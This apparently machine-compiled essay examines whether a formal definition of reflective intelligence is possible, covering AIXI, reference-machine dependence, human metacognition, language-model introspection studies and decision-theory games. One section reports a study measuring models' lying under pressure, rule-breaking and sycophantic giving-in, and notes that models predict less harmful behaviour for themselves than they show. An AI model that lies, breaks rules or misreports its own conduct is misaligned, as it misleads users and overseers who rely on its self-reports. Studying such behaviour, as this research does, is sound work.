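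Under the formal definition, two programs with the same policy get the same score, however they work inside. If the environments simulate only histories up to a certain length, a large enough table of actions can match any agent. Similarly, Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a table of AIXI's first actions can come as close to AIXI's Legg–Hutter score as one likes. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, a table covering the first ten actions comes within 0.001 of AIXI's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. With four possible percepts, that table needs about 350,000 entries.

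Doing well with a short table is harder in extended environments, because they can simulate the agent's eleventh or thousandth step before it has taken its second. One environment in the practical battery also counts the steps that the agent's program takes to choose an action, so a fast table and a slow reasoner with the same policy would get different rewards.

Alexander and colleagues would say that a fixed rule may suit one environment but won't suit many. Suppose another version of the tempting button reverses the rewards in empty rooms. In that version, always pressing earns 1 per turn and never pressing earns −1, so an agent that might face either version has to find out which one it is in.

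The agent can do so without thinking about itself. It presses every button for a hundred rooms, presses none for the next hundred, and then keeps the rule that earned more reward. In the original version the two averages would be about −0.5 and 0.5, so the difference is easy to detect. The method works because the agent in the environment's simulation follows whichever rule the real agent is trying at the time. The agent has to remember which rule that is, but this is a self-model only in the weakest sense.

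The claim that good average performance requires self-reflection is therefore plausible but unproven. An agent that experiments with whole rules may take far too long when there are many to try, while one that can predict its own behaviour might save most of that time. If so, the score would measure how efficiently an agent learns about its own dispositions, and any comparison would have to account for computing time and experience.

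### What AIXI would score

AIXI has no score under the definition, which covers only computable agents because the environments have to simulate them.

If the environment had an imaginary device that reports what AIXI would do after any history, it would not be an ordinary program, and AIXI would no longer be guaranteed the highest score. AIXI chooses the best action after each history separately, which finds the best policy only if each action affects nothing but what comes after it. With the tempting button, the agent's reward in its current room also depends on what it would do in a room it has not entered.

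AIXI might still do well there by adopting a false hypothesis, as it can against its twin. Suppose it considers a program in which empty rooms give a reward of 1 if the agent left the last button alone, and −1 otherwise. AIXI loses 2 points by leaving one button alone, but if the program is right, it gains 6 over the average of three empty rooms per button. If AIXI gives the program enough weight to try this, and would also leave the next button alone, the real environment gives 1 in the empty rooms and seems to confirm the program. With less favourable starting weights, AIXI would keep pressing buttons for ever and earn −0.5 per turn.

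AIXItl is computable, and the environments have no time limit, so it does have a score, though no computer could calculate it in practice. Alternatively, the environments could consult a reflective oracle, which would let them simulate reflective AIXI. Greater accuracy might not help that agent. If it knew exactly how the tempting button worked and when the game would end, it would press any button on the last turn. Holding back on the turn before then couldn't improve the last reward, so it would press on that turn too, and so on back to the first turn.

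### How much depends on the reference machine

The choice of reference machine makes little difference to Solomonoff's predictions, but under either score it can reverse the ranking of two agents.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, constructs a machine that computes one chosen environment when given the one-bit program "1". Programs for any other environment must start with eleven zeros. The chosen environment therefore has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than 0.001. An agent's score is half its reward in the chosen environment, plus a negligible amount from the others.

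Hibbard applies this to AIXI. One can use a table of what AIXI would do in its first n steps to construct an environment that gives AIXI no reward in those steps and gives some other agent the maximum. If early rewards make up most of the score, a measure whose machine gives a high weight to this environment can rank the other agent above AIXI. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if it uses the same machine as the measure.

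Leike and Hutter proved stronger results. An AIXI built with one universal Turing machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

The problem carries over to Υ′, because Hibbard's construction uses only the lengths of programs, not what they do. If the favourite environment is the tempting button, an agent that never presses it does about as well as any agent can. If it is Legg and Hutter's coin-guessing game, the supposed score for self-reflection measures little besides coin-guessing. If it is an environment that gives the maximum reward to any agent whose first action matches a given agent's, that given agent scores as one of the most self-reflective possible.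 One also cannot dismiss an environment that punishes freezing as contrived without saying which machine makes it complicated.

Some restrictions on the machine are easy to justify, such as requiring it to be unbiased in a certain sense. Alexander and colleagues cite a result by Alexander and Hutter that, with such a machine, every agent that ignores its rewards has a Legg–Hutter score of 0. This prevents an agent that does nothing from scoring high, but it does not determine how to rank agents that do learn.

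Giving every environment the same weight does not solve the problem either. Hibbard considers all environments that have a given number of internal states and never return to an earlier one. If they count equally, every agent gets the same score, because the past provides no information about the future. He suggests writing the environments as programs in an ordinary language with built-in arithmetic, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length, so that the environments resemble the physical world in which people developed their idea of intelligence.

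The 25 environments of Alexander and colleagues are also short programs in an ordinary language, and choosing which ones to include has the same influence as choosing the machine in the formula. People and machines meet others who predict them, copy them or read their code, which is a reason to include environments like Newcomb's problem, but it is harder to justify including the one that runs history backwards.

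## Does self-knowledge vary separately from general ability in people and language models?

Yudkowsky claims that people have an ability AIXI lacks, so it matters how well people know themselves and whether this is separate from general intelligence. People often misreport the reasons for their choices. Their confidence in an answer does help predict whether it is right, and how well it does so seems to have little to do with intelligence, although psychologists struggle to measure this reliably. Some language models predict their own behaviour better than other models predict it, but mostly on simple tasks, and the advantage often disappears under stricter comparisons.

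### Reasons for choices people never made

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph.

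According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87% of the swaps at the time and still hadn't noticed 70% of them after the experiment ended. Some participants justified their choice with a feature found only in the face they had been handed, which cannot have been why they chose the other one. Researchers call the effect choice blindness and have since found it with tastes, smells and moral opinions.

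*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people's reasons for swapped and real choices did not differ significantly in features such as certainty, specificity and emotion. A confident, detailed explanation is therefore weak evidence that the speaker knows what caused the choice. However, people may notice more than they admit. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from their pupils and behaviour that they detect swaps covertly.

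Poor knowledge of one's reasons need not matter in the game against a copy, because a player can know that the copy will choose as he does and still be wrong about why. It might matter more when two copies carry a table together, but the experiment with swapped photographs did not test whether people can predict their own actions.

### Knowing when one is right

Metacognition is psychologists' term for judging one's own judgements. In a typical experiment, a participant decides which of two kinds of stimulus she has just seen and then rates her confidence. If her metacognition is good, she is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. But even if a skilled participant and a beginner know themselves equally well, the skilled participant's confidence will separate right from wrong answers better because she has better evidence. A fair measure of metacognition therefore has to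 account for skill at the task.

The usual measure of skill is d′ ("d-prime"). It is the difference between the average evidence that each of the two stimuli produces in the participant, divided by the size of the random variation from trial to trial. With no bias towards either answer, a d′ of 2 gives 84% correct answers and a d′ of 1 gives 69%. Meta-d′ describes the confidence ratings on the same scale. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* defines it as the d′ that an ideal judge of her own answers would have needed to produce the ratings. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is called metacognitive efficiency.

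Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol each have a d′ of 2, and each is confident about 59% of her right answers. They differ only in how often they are confident about their wrong answers. If both stimuli produce equally variable evidence, the standard calculation gives these values.

| | Correct answers | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Meta-d′ | Meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 84% | 59% | 14% | 2 | 1 |
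| Beth | 84% | 59% | 36% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Carol | 84% | 59% | 59% | 0 | 0 |

Ann's confidence uses all the evidence behind her answers. Beth's ratio of 0.5 means her confidence is as informative as that of an ideal judge with half her skill, who would get 69% right. Carol is just as good at the task but cannot tell when she is wrong. The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance when someone answers in a hurry and then notices the mistake.

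Some evidence suggests that people do differ in this way. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* compared a general-knowledge test with a recognition test. Metacognitive ability had almost no correlation with accuracy in either test (−0.06 and 0.15), but people who were good at judging their answers in one tended to be good at it in the other (0.40). *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* found correlations in metacognitive efficiency for five of six pairs of tasks. One of those five pairs was visual perception and memory for facts, even though skill at one did not predict skill at the other.

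*Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function* found that over 99% of the variation in metacognitive efficiency was not shared with tests of reasoning, short-term memory and planning. This is weaker evidence for a separate ability than it looks, because the unshared variation includes measurement error. Random scores would also have shared almost nothing with the other tests.

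Measurement error can make the correlation between efficiency and intelligence look weaker than it is. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures and found that most have poor test-retest reliability, so the same person can score quite differently on another occasion. If the true correlation were 0.5, but the efficiency test had a reliability of only 0.3 and the intelligence test one of 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.24. The ratio also doesn't fully remove the effect of skill. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed data from 6,912 people and found no current measure that was independent of task performance.

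The correlations between tasks are the better evidence, since random error would not carry over from one task to another. They suggest that people differ in how well they judge their own answers, partly independently of how good the answers are. But judging one's own answers is a narrow form of reasoning about one's own reasoning, and the correlations don't show that people who do it well are also good at predicting their own actions or would recognise a copy of themselves.

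### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing facts about yourself that other people do not have, such as knowing that you are hungry without watching yourself eat. A correct statement about oneself is not enough to demonstrate privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a language model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Later tests showed that its answer depended on the style of the sentence. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and any reader could have made the same guess from the sentence.

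A better test compares the model with an informed observer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" would be. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues then trained a different model on the same record of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had seen in training.

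| | Accuracy at predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy at predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

General ability cannot explain the result, because each model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does. GPT-4o was the more capable model, yet it predicted Llama much worse than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

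Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's responses, without telling it about the change. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. The researchers suggest that a model may answer such questions by simulating itself, working out internally what it would write and then picking out the second character.

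This would also explain where the method failed. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story, presumably because they could not simulate such a long text in one step. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether they would abandon an answer under pressure. Llama scored 74.5% when predicting itself, while GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama. Training in self-prediction also did not clearly improve the models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves, the ability that matters most in Yudkowsky's game.

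### When the observer is nearly identical

Llama's advantage could arise because GPT-4o differs from it in many ways. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

The study measured each model's preference between two sentences by the probability that it would produce each one, and by its answer to a question such as which sentence is better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match a near-identical model's.

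The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than the correlation between one model's answers and the probabilities of another that differed only in its random start. Simpler questions about which word should come next gave the same result. Song and colleagues point out that Binder's team had trained its models to predict themselves and had not controlled for similarity between models. They also accept that their null result does not rule out that larger or closed models would do better.

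Knowledge that fits a near-copy equally well is not privileged, but it could still be useful, because an agent needs it when it meets a machine with the same design. The control therefore removes some knowledge that matters in Yudkowsky's game along with some that does not.

The same question applies to two positive results. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training predict themselves better than other models predict them (p = 0.021, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 50). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helps people or programs predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that gave the same answer, even if the other model is stronger. But the second study compared models only with those from other families,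 and neither study used near-identical models.

Naphade and colleagues also found that a good score on one task did not carry over to others. Llama 3.3 70B was the best at predicting its own words, scoring 60.4%, but it scored only 42% at identifying which of five versions of a question had produced one of its responses. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 61% on that task. In people, metacognitive efficiency correlates across tasks, which is one reason to treat it as a single ability. These results give less reason to treat self-knowledge in language models that way.

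### Noticing a change inside

Another kind of experiment alters a model's internal state and tests whether the model can detect the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Claude models (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text). Lindsey told the models that a researcher might do this and asked whether they noticed anything. The models sometimes reported an injected thought and occasionally named the concept. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, notes that the production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

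Someone reading only the prompt could not know about the injection, so a model that detects it has a kind of access that the temperature test did not show. But this detection may be crude. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can notice that something is odd without reliably identifying what it is.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding a third type of trial. They put an instruction in the text telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept, and left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they only had to tell injection trials from normal ones. With the new trials included, both often reported an injection when there was only an instruction. When they could also answer that the text had been manipulated, Llama performed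 near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues add that even perfect detection would not prove that a model represents its own states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeded a threshold, and it would be right every time without representing itself at all.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that the required information can be easy to find. They disturbed OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activations.

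| | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The trace was there long before the model could report it. Rubin and colleagues could even recover it, less accurately, from untrained networks with random weights. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on where they made the change, falling from 89.6% at the first layer of the network to 37.7% at the seventh. Finding the disturbed sentence may therefore take little more than learning to read a trace that any such network carries.

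Training can make models much better at detecting injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which a trained model detected injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and named 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in training, again with no false alarms. Larger models also seem to do better. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), three Gemma models of increasing size scored about 85%, 90% and 95% at comparing the strength of injections. On this measure, self-knowledge tends to rise with general ability.

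### Predicting one's own conduct

People who ask a model about itself usually want to know how it will behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions with their measured behaviour in nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure, breaking rules and giving in to a user who wrongly objects. They tested nine models from six companies, three of them both with and without reasoning. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual rates across situations, so 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

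| What the predictor saw or answered | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself was no better for predicting its behaviour than asking it about AI in general. For example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to objections in any subject, but its actual rate varied by subject. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

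These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have no distinctive behaviour to know about. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of reliably measurable variation that was specific to each model ranged from about 4% in a test of ability to about 97% in tests of whether agents follow policies. So in some evaluations, a model had plenty to know about itself. Larger models were better at predicting AI systems in general, but no better at saying how they themselves differed. Training a model on its own record helped it predict the behaviour in that record, but also changed that behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

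Two other studies gave a model and an observer the same information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and found that each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. In *The Quine Test* (2026), models wrote descriptions of themselves from a record of 90 of their own choices, and other models wrote descriptions from the same record. The self-descriptions scored 0.78 for fidelity and the descriptions by other models scored 0.77. Models that described themselves without the record scored higher, at 0.90, but they were given a different prompt and different information, so the difference does not show that they had privileged access to themselves.

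Confidence in factual answers is a possible exception to this dependence on general knowledge. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how much information four models' confidence carried about whether their answers were right. It used a different statistic from meta-d′/d′, which is undefined for open-ended questions. The best model's confidence carried about twice as much information as the worst's, and the models' accuracy did not predict how informative their confidence was. Four models are too few to show that the two abilities are generally unrelated. An earlier version of the paper also reported an inverse relation between them, which turned out to be largely the result of a scoring error.

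Researchers can therefore measure self-knowledge while allowing for general ability, either by dividing out skill, as psychologists do, or by having two models predict each other. The evidence that self-knowledge varies separately from general ability is moderate for people's confidence and weak for language models. Binder's crossed comparison is the strongest evidence for models, but it concerns short answers, and the result has not held for some other tasks.

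### Why bounded minds do not settle the question about AIXI

Access to oneself probably helped in these experiments because every predictor had limited data and computing power. Suppose that AIXI asked questions of Llama 70B, set to give the same answer to a given question each time. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, the model takes about 1.1 trillion bits, so some program of roughly that length reproduces its behaviour exactly. Hutter's bound would then limit AIXI's total squared error to about 390 billion, though the actual error might be far smaller. Because this limit is finite, AIXI would eventually predict Llama's answers at least as well as Llama does.

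Llama therefore needs less data and calculation than an observer, because it can run itself instead of learning what it would do. This advantage is valuable to any real mind, and it fits the finding that self-prediction can replace some of a planner's work. But it does not show that people or language models have something that unlimited prediction could not replace.

Researchers cannot run the test on AIXI itself either, because it is not computable and no observer model could learn its behaviour exactly. None of these experiments varies whether an agent connects its own actions to a machine in the world, the connection AIXI has trouble making when it faces its twin. They also measure reports and predictions rather than the extra reward that the claim about AIXI requires.

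## What would a formal definition of reflective intelligence have to capture?

A formal definition of reflective intelligence would have to specify a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument object that anyone can find games that reward a favourite trait and others that punish it. The best reply is to choose the tasks by a general rule. The score also has to measure self-knowledge rather than general ability or a trick for winning one game. Each of the four main candidates for a definition fails some of these requirements, and nobody has proved a theorem that would settle the claim about AIXI.

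### Are the games cherry-picked?

The objection has a mathematical form. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. So if AIXI beats some agent in one environment, that agent beats AIXI in another, even if the agent does nothing. A list of games that AIXI loses is therefore easy to compile and proves little.

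Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that no way of making decisions wins in every setting. A mind reader could, for example, give $1,000,000 only to people who would take both prizes in Newcomb's problem. They therefore compare decision theories only on "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand. In an example from *Fair problem class*, paying $10 to anyone who chooses X over Y is fair, but paying only those who choose X because it comes first in the alphabet is unfair, since the payment then depends on the agent's reasons. Newcomb's problem and the game against a copy are fair by this standard.

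In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares argues that these fair but seemingly odd games are ordinary, because people constantly reveal what they are going to do through facial expressions, tone of voice and habit, and others act on what they see. His simplest example is a job interview, where people who are going to be bold look confident and people who are going to be timid look shy. A candidate who looks confident gets the job, worth $100,000, however he then behaves. A candidate who looks shy doesn't get it, and if he then acts boldly the interviewer laughs at him, which costs him the equivalent of $10.

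Once the interview has begun, timidity seems the safer choice, since it never costs anything and may save $10. But candidates who reason this way look shy and get nothing. The interviewer need not be a good judge of character for this to matter. If she reads candidates correctly with probability q, boldness pays more on average when

$$100{,}000\,q-10\,(1-q)>100{,}000\,(1-q),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>0.500025.$$

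She only has to do slightly better than a coin toss, because the job matters much more than the embarrassment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, the corresponding threshold is about 71%.

Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* suggests that voting may be the most realistic case, since a large electorate probably includes at least some people who reason much as you do. Copies can be closer in software. A trading program may share a market with hundreds of near-identical programs, and it will do worse if it cannot predict their trades from its own.

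Several readers thought Soares had overstated his case. One pointed out that a signal must not only correlate with a person's choice but also be one that would have been different if the person's disposition had been different. Another discussed a stranded traveller whose driver will take him to town only if he looks likely to pay on arrival. If the traveller means to pay, but after reaching town hears a new argument against paying, he can keep his money without having looked dishonest. A third reader suspected that agents need a good model of reputations rather than a new way of making decisions. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, argues that cases where the decision rules disagree are rare, and that one can often deal with them by changing other parts of the problem description.

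These objections concern how much reflectivity matters, not whether a test of it is arbitrary. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) explain how to test a specialised ability by choosing a whole class of environments. To test prediction without planning, for instance, they would use environments where actions affect rewards but not observations. Few real situations are like that, but the class is chosen to fit the ability, not to make some agent lose. The class of environments that respond to what the agent would do is likewise chosen to fit the ability being tested.

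That rule also allows odd environments, such as the one that runs history backwards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies learning programs in a narrower class of environments. As Alexander and colleagues describe it, an environment in this class may depend on the agent's hypothetical actions only in situations that differ from the real one in the latest observation. The class includes Newcomb's problem and the tempting button, but excludes reversed histories and the reward for ignoring rewards.

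The reply therefore answers the charge of cherry-picking. It is less convincing as evidence that AIXI's weakness would hurt its performance much in practice, because most dealings between people are repeated, and AIXI can learn a lot from repetition.

### Conditions for a definition

A formal definition of reflective intelligence should be able to give different scores to two agents that predict and plan equally well in ordinary environments. A raw task score cannot isolate reflectivity, because a better planner scores higher on almost any task. Psychologists face the same problem when they try to separate a person's knowledge of her own accuracy from her skill.

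The score should count only reward, though some philosophers would object. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz holds that confessing is rational for a prisoner whose clone faces the same choice, even though two prisoners who irrationally stayed silent would get one year each instead of five. Someone who agrees with him can still use a definition based on reward, but has to treat the score as a measure of how much reward an agent gets, not of how rational it is.

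A low reward also does not prove that an agent lacks self-knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can predict the agent perfectly and knows whether her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't. An agent who follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying is a sign that she has no termites. Suppose that 1% of houses have them. The expected loss of an agent who pays is then

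$$0.99\times 1{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000=10{,}990$$

dollars, while one who refuses loses $10,000 on average. The agent who pays may understand herself perfectly. Her mistake is to pay for good news that the payment doesn't bring about.

A causal agent can make the opposite mistake. In another example from *Functional Decision Theory*, Death has correctly predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. For $1 the man can buy a truly random coin, and letting it choose the city would give him an even chance of escape. According to the paper, a causal agent declines. He knows that Death will be wherever he goes, but he compares the cities as if Death's location were unrelated to his choice, so one of them seems to offer at least an even chance without the coin. To attribute a difference in reward to self-knowledge, a tester must therefore compare agents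 that use the same decision theory.

The definition also has to apply to agents with limited time and memory, since nobody can test any others. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want a test that works for systems of any ability and speed, and that gives a rough score early and a more accurate one later. A test of reflectivity should also specify how much computation each agent can use, because a self-model may simply be a way to save computation.

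They also warn that fairly simple, specialised programs can cheat psychometric tests. The program that cooperates only with its own source code would cheat a test of reflective intelligence in the same way, because it would get full marks against a copy of itself while having no other ability. Any list of tasks published in advance is open to this kind of cheating. The tester should draw new tasks after the designer has finished the agent, and should check that deleting the self-model removes the agent's advantage.

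Changing the reference machine should not change the result. Some machines reverse the ranking of two agents, and Leike and Hutter construct one that makes every agent equal. Suppose an agent has a fixed lifespan and chooses between two actions at each step. Each program on their machine begins with one extra bit for every step, and where the bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. The Legg–Hutter score sums over every pattern of swaps with equal weight, so each action has the same average result and all policies get the same score. A definition should therefore avoid reference machines or give the same ranking for every machine in some reasonable family.

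Knowing oneself also differs from predicting something without knowing that it is oneself. Suppose a nurse reads an anonymous list of blood results and correctly predicts that patient 17 will faint within the hour. She is patient 17, but she doesn't know it, so she gets into her car. Her prediction is accurate but useless to her until someone tells her whose blood it was. A test could give an agent a full description of several machines and then measure how much more reward it gets after learning which of them it is. AIXI has this kind of difficulty with its twin and with the magnet.

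Finally, the definition should specify which sense of reflectivity it measures. An agent might predict its own actions well but be unable to find its processor in a room, recognise a copy of itself, or judge a proposed change to its own reasoning. Combining these abilities into one score would hide such differences.

### Four candidates

Researchers have proposed or used four measures that could serve as a definition. The table shows how each does on the seven conditions.

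| Condition | Score on extended environments | Membership of own hypothesis class | Privileged self-prediction | Self-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates agents of equal ordinary ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counts only reward | Yes | No | Only if correct predictions earn reward | No |
| Applies to bounded agents | Yes | Only with a narrow class | Yes | Yes |
| Excludes tables and fixed rules | No | Only with a broad class | Partly | Partly |
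| Survives a change of reference machine | No | Yes | Yes, but depends on the questions | Yes |
| Separates knowing oneself from predicting an object | No | No | Partly | No |
| Specifies the sense of reflectivity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alexander and colleagues prove that extended environments can distinguish between agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment. In their proof, one agent always takes action a. The other does the same, except that it takes action b after one history in which it has already taken b. That history can never occur, because neither agent would have taken the earlier b. An extended environment can still simulate what an agent would do after that history, and theirs gives a reward of 1 if the agent would take a and 0 otherwise. They also prove that two such agents can have different total scores, but that proof relies on choosing a reference machine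 that gives almost all the weight to this environment.

The example also shows a weakness of the measure, because the agent that earns more reward has no self-model and takes action a whatever happens. Alexander and colleagues compare an extended environment to a game whose rules depend on what is in a box. Players may look inside without penalty, so those who look have an advantage. In an extended environment, the agent itself is the box. But a player can also do well without looking, by luck or by trying different moves.

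To make luck less useful, the researchers combined extended environments with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. In one combination, the program has two joysticks that work the same way, and it loses reward whenever it uses a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its past rewards had been 0. The researchers ran two learning programs, DQN and PPO, for 10,000 rounds each and repeated the test with ten sets of random numbers. Both programs did significantly better with the reality check, the modification that makes a program repeat its first action in any history it could not have produced. But the reality check is still a fixed rule that a designer can attach to any program, so a better score does not show that the program has learned anything about itself.

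Whether an agent belongs to its own hypothesis class depends on its beliefs, not on its reward. The choice of reference machine does not matter either, because membership requires only a non-zero weight and every universal machine can run every program. However, membership is trivial when the class is narrow. For example, an agent that believes everyone always defects, and therefore always defects itself, belongs to its own class.

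*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* excludes such cases with a list of formal requirements. The agent must consider every computable universe and every universe that results when one of the policies it considers interacts with one of the environments. Those policies must include the agent's own. AIXI fails these requirements, and so does joint AIXI, because its own behaviour can create a universe outside its class. Agents with suitable oracles meet the requirements, but no real machine can, so a definition for bounded agents would need a smaller class that is still broad enough to be interesting. The requirements also do not cover cases where the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. Even an agent that meets such a standard may not benefit from it, since reflective AIXI can describe its copy exactly and still defect.

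Privileged self-prediction controls best for differences in general ability, because it compares an agent's predictions of itself with those of an informed observer. An agent that always goes left gets no credit for predicting this, since any observer could do the same. But a program that carried a private table of its answers to likely questions would get credit. The result also depends on the choice of questions, much as other measures depend on the choice of reference machine. Language models, for example, showed an advantage on some kinds of question and none on others. And since an observer with unlimited resources would eventually predict the agent as well as it predicts itself, this measure cannot identify the irreplaceable ability that the claim about AIXI requires.

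The main difficulty in defining self-trust is specifying when it is justified. A program could trust its successors completely by accepting every proposed upgrade, or avoid all bad changes by rejecting every one, so neither behaviour shows that its trust is justified. Löb's theorem rules out a general proof that one's own reasoning is sound, and logical induction guarantees a weaker kind of trust only in the long run. A tester could instead offer an agent a mixture of good and bad upgrades and measure the reward it earns afterwards. This would bring reward into the definition, but an agent might pass just by being a good judge of any reasoner, including those unrelated to it.

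None of the four assesses whether an agent can locate itself as a physical part of the world, which is the ability at issue in the anvil argument. The test with several machines would come closer, but it would still need a general rule for choosing the machines and the dangers.

### A toy separation

A small example shows how a score might isolate a self-model. Agent A recognises any program identical to its own. Agent B is the same program without this ability, so it treats a copy of itself as an unknown program that is equally likely to take either of two actions. For each possible answer, both agents consider what would happen if their own program gave that answer everywhere they know it is running.

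They face two ordinary tasks, a choice of levers and a maze, and both earn 0.8 on the levers and 0.6 in the maze. They also play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, with the usual payoffs divided by 5, and a version of Newcomb's problem. In this version, a closed box contains 0.9 if a simulation of the player leaves a visible prize of 0.1, and nothing otherwise.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B expects 0.3 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting, so it defects. Its copy does too, and B gets 0.2. In Newcomb's problem, B expects 0.45 from taking only the closed box and 0.55 from taking both prizes. It takes both, as does the simulation, so the box is empty and B gets 0.1. A accounts for the fact that the other program will make the same choice as A, so it cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and gets 0.6. In Newcomb's problem, it takes only the closed box and gets 0.9.

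| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Maze | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Newcomb's problem | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, A scores 0.725 and B scores 0.425. The agents differ only in whether they recognise themselves, so the whole gap comes from the self-model. An examiner who used only the first two tasks would see no difference between them.

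If the Prisoner's Dilemma has weight p and Newcomb's problem has weight n, with all four weights adding up to 1, A's lead over B is 0.4p + 0.8n. The lead is 0.3 when the four tasks have equal weight. It falls to 0.06 when the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem have 5% each and the two ordinary tasks share the rest, and to 0.012 when they have 1% each. No choice of weights can put B ahead, because A does at least as well as B on every task.

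Ranking B above A requires a task that A does worse on. *Functional Decision Theory* mentions a suitable one, a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of one particular agent. Suppose the game contains a copy of A and gives a reward of 1 to any player who acts differently from it. A always gets 0, and B gets 1 if it happens to act differently. In that case, A would still be ahead by 0.04 if the five tasks were weighted equally. But if this game had a weight of 30%, and the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem had 20% each, B would be ahead by 0.06.

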